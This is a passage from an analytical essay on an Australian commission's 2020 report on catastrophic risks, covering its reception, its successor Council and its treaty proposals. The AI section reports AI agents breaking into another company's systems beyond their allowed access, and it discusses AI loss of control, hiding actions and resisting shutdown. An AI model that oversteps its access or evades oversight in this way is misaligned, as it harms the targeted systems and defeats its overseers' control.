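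Walsh had good reasons to concentrate on nearer harms. People could already see and measure them, and governments already had laws they could use, whereas nobody in 2020 could run an experiment on a superintelligence. Ord's best reply is that a permanent loss of control gives no second chance, so researchers have to start work before the evidence is conclusive. The editors could have included both views by describing the harms Walsh listed and adding a paragraph on loss of control, with a note that experts disagreed about it. Leaving out loss of control was a serious omission for a report on threats to human survival.

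### Later wording from the Commission and the Council

The Commission's next statements took the same approach. In early 2021 Hunter and Hewson listed "the poorly regulated use of artificial intelligence" among the risks. They called technology a "more insidious threat", acknowledged its benefits to health and wellbeing, and wanted people to discuss both sides openly. After a Commission webinar with the catastrophic risk researcher Luke Kemp, Hunter warned of "dangerous use of AI". The webinar's remedies were better democracy, better economics and more value placed on caring. These might make governments more willing to regulate AI, but they don't specify what the regulations should require.

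Douglas presented the Council's list in The Canberra Times, where the risk became "uncontrolled proliferation of technology including artificial intelligence". "Proliferation" suggests a worry about how many people have the technology, as with nuclear weapons, which would be a reason to restrict access. Douglas suggested that Canberra begin with food security and didn't propose restricting access to technology.

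The 2024 roundtable went a little further. The summary in *A World Call to Action* (2024), by the Club of Rome and the Council for the Human Future, lists "uncontrolled use of AI" among its crises and proposes regulating all new technologies according to ethical, environmental and social justice principles. On a page for the Council, Cribb calls for a World Technology Commission to oversee dangerous technologies and help prevent pandemics, but doesn't say what powers it would have or who would belong to it. Cribb also names science laboratories as a possible source of new diseases, which fills one of the gaps in the 2020 report.

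Other participants in 2024 disagreed about whether AI was mainly a danger or a help. The Climate Foundation warned of "conquest via AI and autonomous weapons", while the World Academy of Art and Science wanted AI tutors for everyone with an internet connection. None of them discussed AI escaping human control. The summary says humans could become extinct "under certain climate and war scenarios", with no mention of AI. This omission is harder to excuse than the one in 2020, because in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

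### AI in 2026

Neither the Commission nor the Council appears to have issued a statement on AI in 2025 or 2026, but two contributors to the 2020 report have written about it. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, Cribb (2026) asked ChatGPT how AI could cause human extinction and published its answer with comments. Cribb now thinks self-improving AI would be much harder to control than present systems, because it would respond to "its own perceived needs rather than our values".

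Cribb's main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were looking for the answer to a cybersecurity problem they had been assigned, and OpenAI's staff believed the agents had no internet access. Cribb concludes that AI can act on its own initiative. More accurately, the agents used means nobody had approved to pursue a goal people had given them. The incident is still worrying, and it doesn't fit the 2020 report's phrase "if misused", because no user was trying to do harm.

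The post isn't reliable on every detail. Cribb writes that Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Only Coxon did, according to Walsh's September 2026 article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, *How would AI actually kill all humans?* Hubinger was still a senior staff member, and put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%.

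Walsh's article describes five ways this might happen, ordered roughly from least to most probable. The first is a superintelligence that kills people by a method they can't imagine. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh objects that intelligence isn't the same as power, since paperclip factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protests. This objection is fair if the AI acts openly, but less convincing if it hides what it is doing. An AI may also act without permission, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

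Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* names engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation as the scenarios Walsh considers more likely. Each involves a danger the Commission had already listed, so Walsh's thinking is still close to the 2020 report, except that he now describes these as ways AI might kill everyone.

Walsh also takes superintelligence more seriously than his "Terminator" remark suggested. Bill Browne's review of Walsh's book *God AI*, in The Point (2026), reports that Walsh expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime, and refuses to be complacent about extinction. His 2018 book *2062* had already taken its title from the year by which leading experts expected machines to match human intelligence. In September 2026 he thought superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away", but acknowledged that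 AI had just solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics. An extract from *God AI*, published as *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), concerns an advanced AI that carries out a badly thought-out instruction with disastrous results, much as Midas got exactly what he asked for and his food turned to gold. This is close to the problem of wrong goals that worried Ord in 2020.

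The near-term harms have continued too. The Point's reviewer cites AI that bombs a school, takes someone's job or reports a democratic activist to the secret police, none of which requires superhuman intelligence. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts that found AI to be a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. The 2020 editors anticipated military and surveillance uses but did not mention cyberattacks.

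Loss of control has become a mainstream concern. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not make humanity lose control. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. That assessment came out before the break-in at Hugging Face. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

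In Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026), Australian assistant minister Andrew Leigh names rogue AI and engineered pandemics as the most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. He also cites Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, which overstates the risk because Ord's figure includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

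Killing everyone would be difficult even for a very capable AI, since a disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer considers how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, all of which are on the Commission's list, and finds that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Stronger safeguards on nuclear command systems and on laboratories that make DNA to order would therefore reduce the danger from an AI that escaped control or from people who misused one.

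## How the report was received and what its authors did next

The Australian Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientists to interview, hosted the report's online launch on 22 April 2020. Hewson, Hunter and Cribb presented the ten threats. Several news outlets ran stories that day, but much of the writing about the report came from the Commission's own members or their university.

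### Press coverage

ANU, where Hewson and Hunter worked, issued the press release. The two wrote the article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and ScienceAlert republished it three days later. In an article on the ANU site Policy Forum, Hewson (2020) called the pandemic a "dress rehearsal" for worse to come. Policy Forum (2020) then interviewed both of them for its podcast.

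Guardian Australia, The Canberra Times, The New Daily, Australia's Science Channel and RenewEconomy also covered the launch. Guardian Australia traced the Commission's origins to the 2017 university meeting and named several members, as the extract on ANU ICEDS shows.

These outlets were independent of the Commission, but they took a lot of their wording from its report, so their five stories are not five separate judgements of it. Guardian Australia, The New Daily (2020) and The Canberra Times all quoted Hewson as saying that "no government in the world has a plan for meeting all these risks", a sentence that appears word for word in the report. The New Daily also printed, without quotation marks, the report's statement that humanity's ability to harm itself has been accelerating since the mid-twentieth century. Australia's Science Channel's *Ten ‘catastrophic’ threats to our survival highlighted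 in Australian report* (2020) put the same statement in quotation marks under its headline.

Hewson's statement is also a weaker criticism than it sounds. No government organised its planning around Cribb's list, so none could have had a plan for all ten items on it. Many did have plans for pandemics, droughts or terrorist attacks, and an assessment of those plans would have been more useful.

### Five expert comments

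The Science Media Centre collected comments from five experts for journalists and published them on its news portal, Scimex. All were favourable. Two of the experts declared ties: Walsh had contributed to the report, and Sharon Friel, a professor of health equity at ANU, was the Commission's co-vice chair.

Ro McFarlane, a public health academic at the University of Canberra, thought the ten risks might overwhelm some readers and politicians. She pointed them to the Sustainable Development Goals as an existing framework. Australia had made little progress on the goals at home and had slipped to 38th in the global ranking. Some local governments and universities had adopted them, but federal commitment was mostly limited to foreign aid and Indigenous affairs. Her comment was a useful correction, because the report praises the goals and counts Oceania among the regions that had done best.

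Friel's comment is the most interesting because it reads like mild criticism from inside the Commission. She wrote that "we cannot focus on the pathology of the problems", since doing so hides the fact that systems can change. She argued that changing them requires understanding how power, politics and policy affect one another, and that no single policy model will be enough. The report has a great deal on what should change and much less on who could make it happen or resist it.

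David Kemp, a professor of agricultural systems at Charles Sturt University, focused on food and climate. Much of Australia's food grows at latitudes that are getting drier. He expected the country to keep feeding itself but have less to export. He supported regenerative farming, but expected lower yields per hectare as rainfall fell and temperatures rose. That would make the report's plan to free 25 million square kilometres of land harder to carry out, because farmers would need more land to grow the same amount of food.

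Ian Lowe, a former president of the Australian Conservation Foundation, wanted governments to trust experts on the other threats as they had on Covid-19. He wrote that the pandemic might kill a million people, but that billions would die if the world ignored the greater threats, though he gave no basis for the second figure. The first turned out to be far too low, as the World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

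### Who took it up, and who objected

The report soon dropped out of the news. In mid-May, Suzanne York, who directs the population and environment group Transition Earth, wrote in *Blueprint for Planetary Survival* (York, 2020) that it "didn't seem to garner much attention". She attributed this to a "COVID-19 void", in which the pandemic had displaced most other subjects. She liked the report, especially its discussion of population growth.

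Other interest came mostly from people who already knew the Commission. The Green Institute, an Australian think tank, held a webinar with Hunter and Cribb in June, advertised in *Facing Up To Catastrophic Risks* (2020). Its executive director, Tim Hollo, had taken part in the roundtable. In an article with the same title, Hollo found it refreshing that scientists with narrow specialties all saw the threats as intertwined. His recollection is some evidence that the participants agreed on this, but not that they all accepted the further claim that the world must solve the risks at the same time.

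The Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere (MAHB), a network based at Stanford University, added the report to its online library under the title *A Call to All Nations and People* (2020). The report had listed MAHB among its recommended resources.

Public criticism of the report seems to have been rare, but few people appear to have read it closely, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence that people agreed with it. The main exception is Laetus in Praesens' *Organizing the Future of Humanity* (2020), a long commentary by Anthony Judge, who had spent decades compiling an encyclopedia of world problems. Judge disputed little about the individual risks, but he doubted that another list of them would help when earlier reports had been ignored and forgotten. He thought such reports should explain why this keeps happening.

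Judge also asked why the Commission listed ten risks. The Millennium Project has 15 global challenges, the US National Academy of Engineering has 14, and the United Nations went from eight development goals to 17. Judge wondered whether the Commission chose ten because of the Ten Commandments, or because people have ten fingers. The Commission took over Cribb's list, but that doesn't explain why Cribb chose ten. Judge suggested a table with organisations along the top and risks down the side, so that readers could see where the lists agree. The Commission thanks 21 institutions and individuals in an appendix but never compares its list with theirs.

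Judge's best point is that the editors say the risks form a system but don't set out how each one affects the others. Ten risks have 90 possible one-way effects, such as climate change on food supply or food shortages on war, and a grid of them would fit on one page. Many boxes might be empty or uncertain, and the claim that everything is connected would be weakest there.

Judge thought *The Limits to Growth* was still unusual in having mapped such connections. It was a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and former officials. He was wrong to suggest that the Commission didn't recognise the relevance of the Club's work, because the Commission's report cites the 1972 warning in its section on population. His solution is less convincing than his criticism. He spends much of the commentary arranging the ten risks on rotating dodecahedrons, which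 show that the risks could be connected but not which connections are real.

### Food first

The Commission had promised a roundtable on each risk "during the coming months" and began with food. Inspiring NSW (2020) summarised the result, *Food is at the heart of our future*, in June. The Commission warned that the global food system was heading for failure and repeated its earlier proposals for a renewable one. It also called for trustworthy information for consumers and asked governments to treat food as part of national security. It again used a high number, counting a billion undernourished people when the latest United Nations estimate was about 820 million.

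A second food report, addressed to the Australian government, followed in October with contributions from 45 experts and stakeholders. FoodNavigator-Asia's *‘Headed for failure’* (2020) describes the report's main criticism, that Australian food policy was uncoordinated and too complicated. At least 14 federal departments and agencies were involved, and Paul Barratt, the Commission's deputy chair, said that "no one in government owns it". Open Forum's *Our food system needs an overhaul* lists the costs the Commission attributed to the food system: $62 billion a year from obesity, about $21 billion from waste and $4 billion from degraded land. The Commission made seven recommendations, covering governance, urban food, soil, water, industry, nutrition, and research and education.

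This was better policy advice than the first report. It identified who should act and gave them a financial reason to do so. Barratt also accepted that health, sustainability, economic viability and resilience might conflict: "In the short run, there may need to be trade-offs between them." Six months earlier, the Commission had insisted on solutions that made no risk worse.

In 2025 the federal government began work on a national food security strategy. The Commission had asked for one earlier, but a parliamentary committee also recommended a national food plan in 2023, so asking first doesn't show that the Commission prompted the strategy.

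The series then slowed. In early 2021 Hunter and Hewson said that a report on climate change and webinars for young people were forthcoming. It is unclear whether the climate report came out, but even if it did, the series would have covered only two of the ten risks.

### A Commission and a Council

By March 2021 Hewson was chairing a different body, the Council for the Human Future. In The Planetary Press' *Interview Transcript*, recorded shortly before the Council's first conference, he said "we've recently established the council" and read out the report's ten risks. Cribb was a co-founder of the Council, and Douglas, a member, called it "a new body" in The Canberra Times.

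The Council seems to have been a separate organisation rather than the Commission under a new name. Hunter signed her article about the Luke Kemp webinar as the Commission's chair, and the two bodies had separate websites and Twitter accounts. An earlier article by Hunter and Hewson had already called him the Commission's "founding Chairman". None of these sources explains why he and his colleagues wanted a second organisation. They may have disagreed with Hunter, though there is no evidence of that. They may instead have wanted a more international body while the Commission worked in Australia. The only evidence for this is slight: the Commission's Twitter name ended in "AU", and the Council soon found partners abroad.

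The Council held its first large event, an online conference co-hosted with MAHB and Common Home of Humanity, on 20–21 March 2021. The programme in CAMD's *Delivering the Human Future* (2021) listed a separate speaker for most of the ten risks. Soumya Swaminathan of the World Health Organization was to speak on pandemics, Peter Gleick on water and Paul Ehrlich on avoiding a "ghastly future". It also listed Steffen, Ruff, Walsh and Cribb, who had all contributed to the 2020 roundtable. Hewson hoped the conference would lead to a letter asking governments and peoples to develop a clear plan for human survival, which the Commission had recommended in nearly the same words the year before.

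### From a plan to a treaty

Hewson next wrote to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, before Australia's 2022 election to propose a UN office for the prevention of catastrophic risks. According to The Canberra Times, the reply referred him to Australia's representatives at the UN. Douglas, in Pearls and Irritations' *Earth Systems Treaty*, describes a letter in which Hewson asked why the UN wasn't acting on such threats. The answer was that the UN can do only what its members propose and agree. This may be the same letter or a later one, but in both accounts Hewson needed a government to take up the idea.

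By then the Council had a more definite plan that a government could propose. Cribb's *We need an Earth System Treaty to save civilisation* sets out an agreement that states would negotiate and ratify under the UN. Its 14 parts include a ban on nuclear weapons, plans for climate, food, chemicals, population and pandemics, a convention on dangerous technologies, a "World Truth Commission" against disinformation and an "Earth Standard Currency". The treaty would also incorporate all 17 Sustainable Development Goals and the scientific limits known as planetary boundaries. Individuals and companies could sign it as well as states.

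The treaty fills a gap in the 2020 report, which didn't name anyone to prepare the plan. Cribb notes that a single country could start the process by proposing the treaty at the UN. But a treaty this broad gives every government something to object to. If a government had a 90% chance of accepting each of the 14 parts, and each decision were independent, it would have about a 23% chance of accepting them all. The real chance of acceptance would be far lower than 90% for some parts, such as the nuclear ban.

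Cribb wants a single treaty because he thinks narrower proposals leave some threats out. Large packages can also help negotiators, because a country that loses on one issue can gain on another. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in this way between 1973 and 1982. It now governs most of the world's oceans, but the United States has never joined. The convention entered into force in 1994, 21 years after negotiations began, and Cribb thinks the world has much less time than that.

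Signatures from individuals wouldn't bind any government, though millions of them could put pressure on politicians. Cribb hopes the treaty would give a voice to people in repressive countries, some of whom would be taking a serious risk by signing it.

Douglas admitted that the proposal was "a pretty tall order" and that it was perhaps unsurprising that governments weren't rushing to join. Members of the Council still put it to the Prime Minister's Department. They also suggested that Canberra's Legislative Assembly hold a citizens' assembly on the proposal's costs and benefits, which would be a cheap way to find out what people think.

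### The 2024 roundtable

On 27–28 July 2024 the Council and the Club of Rome held an online roundtable. The Council's press release on Scimex, *Roundtable report calls for world action on multiple threats to humanity* (2024), gives the number of participants as 30 organisations and thought leaders. The Club of Rome's *Call for world action on multiple threats* uses the same sentence without the number. The meeting's report lists 24 organisations and two individuals. Participants included York's Transition Earth, MAHB, Extinction Rebellion and the Global Challenges Foundation.

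The release referred to finding "agreed solutions". The Club of Rome and Council for the Human Future's *Roundtable on the Human Future* (2024) describes more limited agreement. The participants supported "the idea of" an Earth System Treaty and strongly endorsed a plan of action, but they didn't try to agree on specific policies. The report's long list of measures is a selection of what people suggested.

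Agreement would have been hard to reach. One proposal was an Earth System Council through which the UN could pass binding environmental law. The Climate Foundation, by contrast, blamed centralised power for much of the trouble and wanted small, self-governing communities that act by consent, with only occasional central action. A treaty could let local communities decide how to meet shared limits, but somebody would still have to enforce those limits.

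It is doubtful whether either body is still active. In March 2026, the Council's author page on the Pearls and Irritations website, *Recent articles by The Council for the Human Future*, listed only the 2024 call to action. This is weak evidence, since the Council may publish elsewhere, and Cribb has continued to write under his own name.

Cribb had also argued for a Human Survival Index, a single number that would combine all the main threats and show whether the danger was rising or falling. The idea doesn't seem to have got beyond the proposal stage. The index would be easy to understand but very hard to calculate, because somebody would have to decide how to weigh a worse harvest against a new missile. An average could also improve while one risk became much more dangerous.

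### Three requests, six years later

The treaty banning nuclear weapons received its fiftieth ratification in October 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, nine months after the launch. The report didn't bring this about. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had been working for a ban since 2007, and it influenced the report through Ruff and Wareham. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

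Australia opposed the treaty in 2020 and has since softened its position. In 2018 the Labor Party had promised to sign and ratify it once in government, subject to conditions such as effective verification. After Labor won the 2022 election, Australia sent an observer to the first meeting of the treaty's members and began to abstain in the annual UN vote on the treaty instead of voting against it. By the end of 2025 Australia still hadn't signed. It relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, which the treaty forbids.

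The federal government has made partial progress on all-hazard risk assessment. Its crisis management framework covers all hazards, but mainly sets out who does what in an emergency. In September 2025 the government published its first National Climate Risk Assessment, which examines the effects of climate change on areas including food, health and ecosystems. This is a serious attempt to trace the consequences of one risk, as the Commission wanted. But it doesn't compare climate change with nuclear war or an engineered virus, so ministers can't use it to decide which of these risks should get more funding.

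The request for a global plan has made the least progress. The 2024 roundtable found no plan for dealing with all the risks "or even agreement to form one". UN members adopted the Pact for the Future at a summit two months later. The pact is non-binding and lists 56 actions on subjects including poverty, climate change, nuclear weapons and digital technology. It is probably the closest governments have come to what the Commission asked for, though it wasn't a response to the Commission and doesn't follow its list. Dixson-Declève and Rockström (2024), in *With climate change now at our doors*, judged that the summit had failed to deliver the urgent action needed. Sandrine Dixson-Declève, then co-president of the Club of Rome, had taken part in the July roundtable, so she was comparing the pact with a plan she had just helped to call for.
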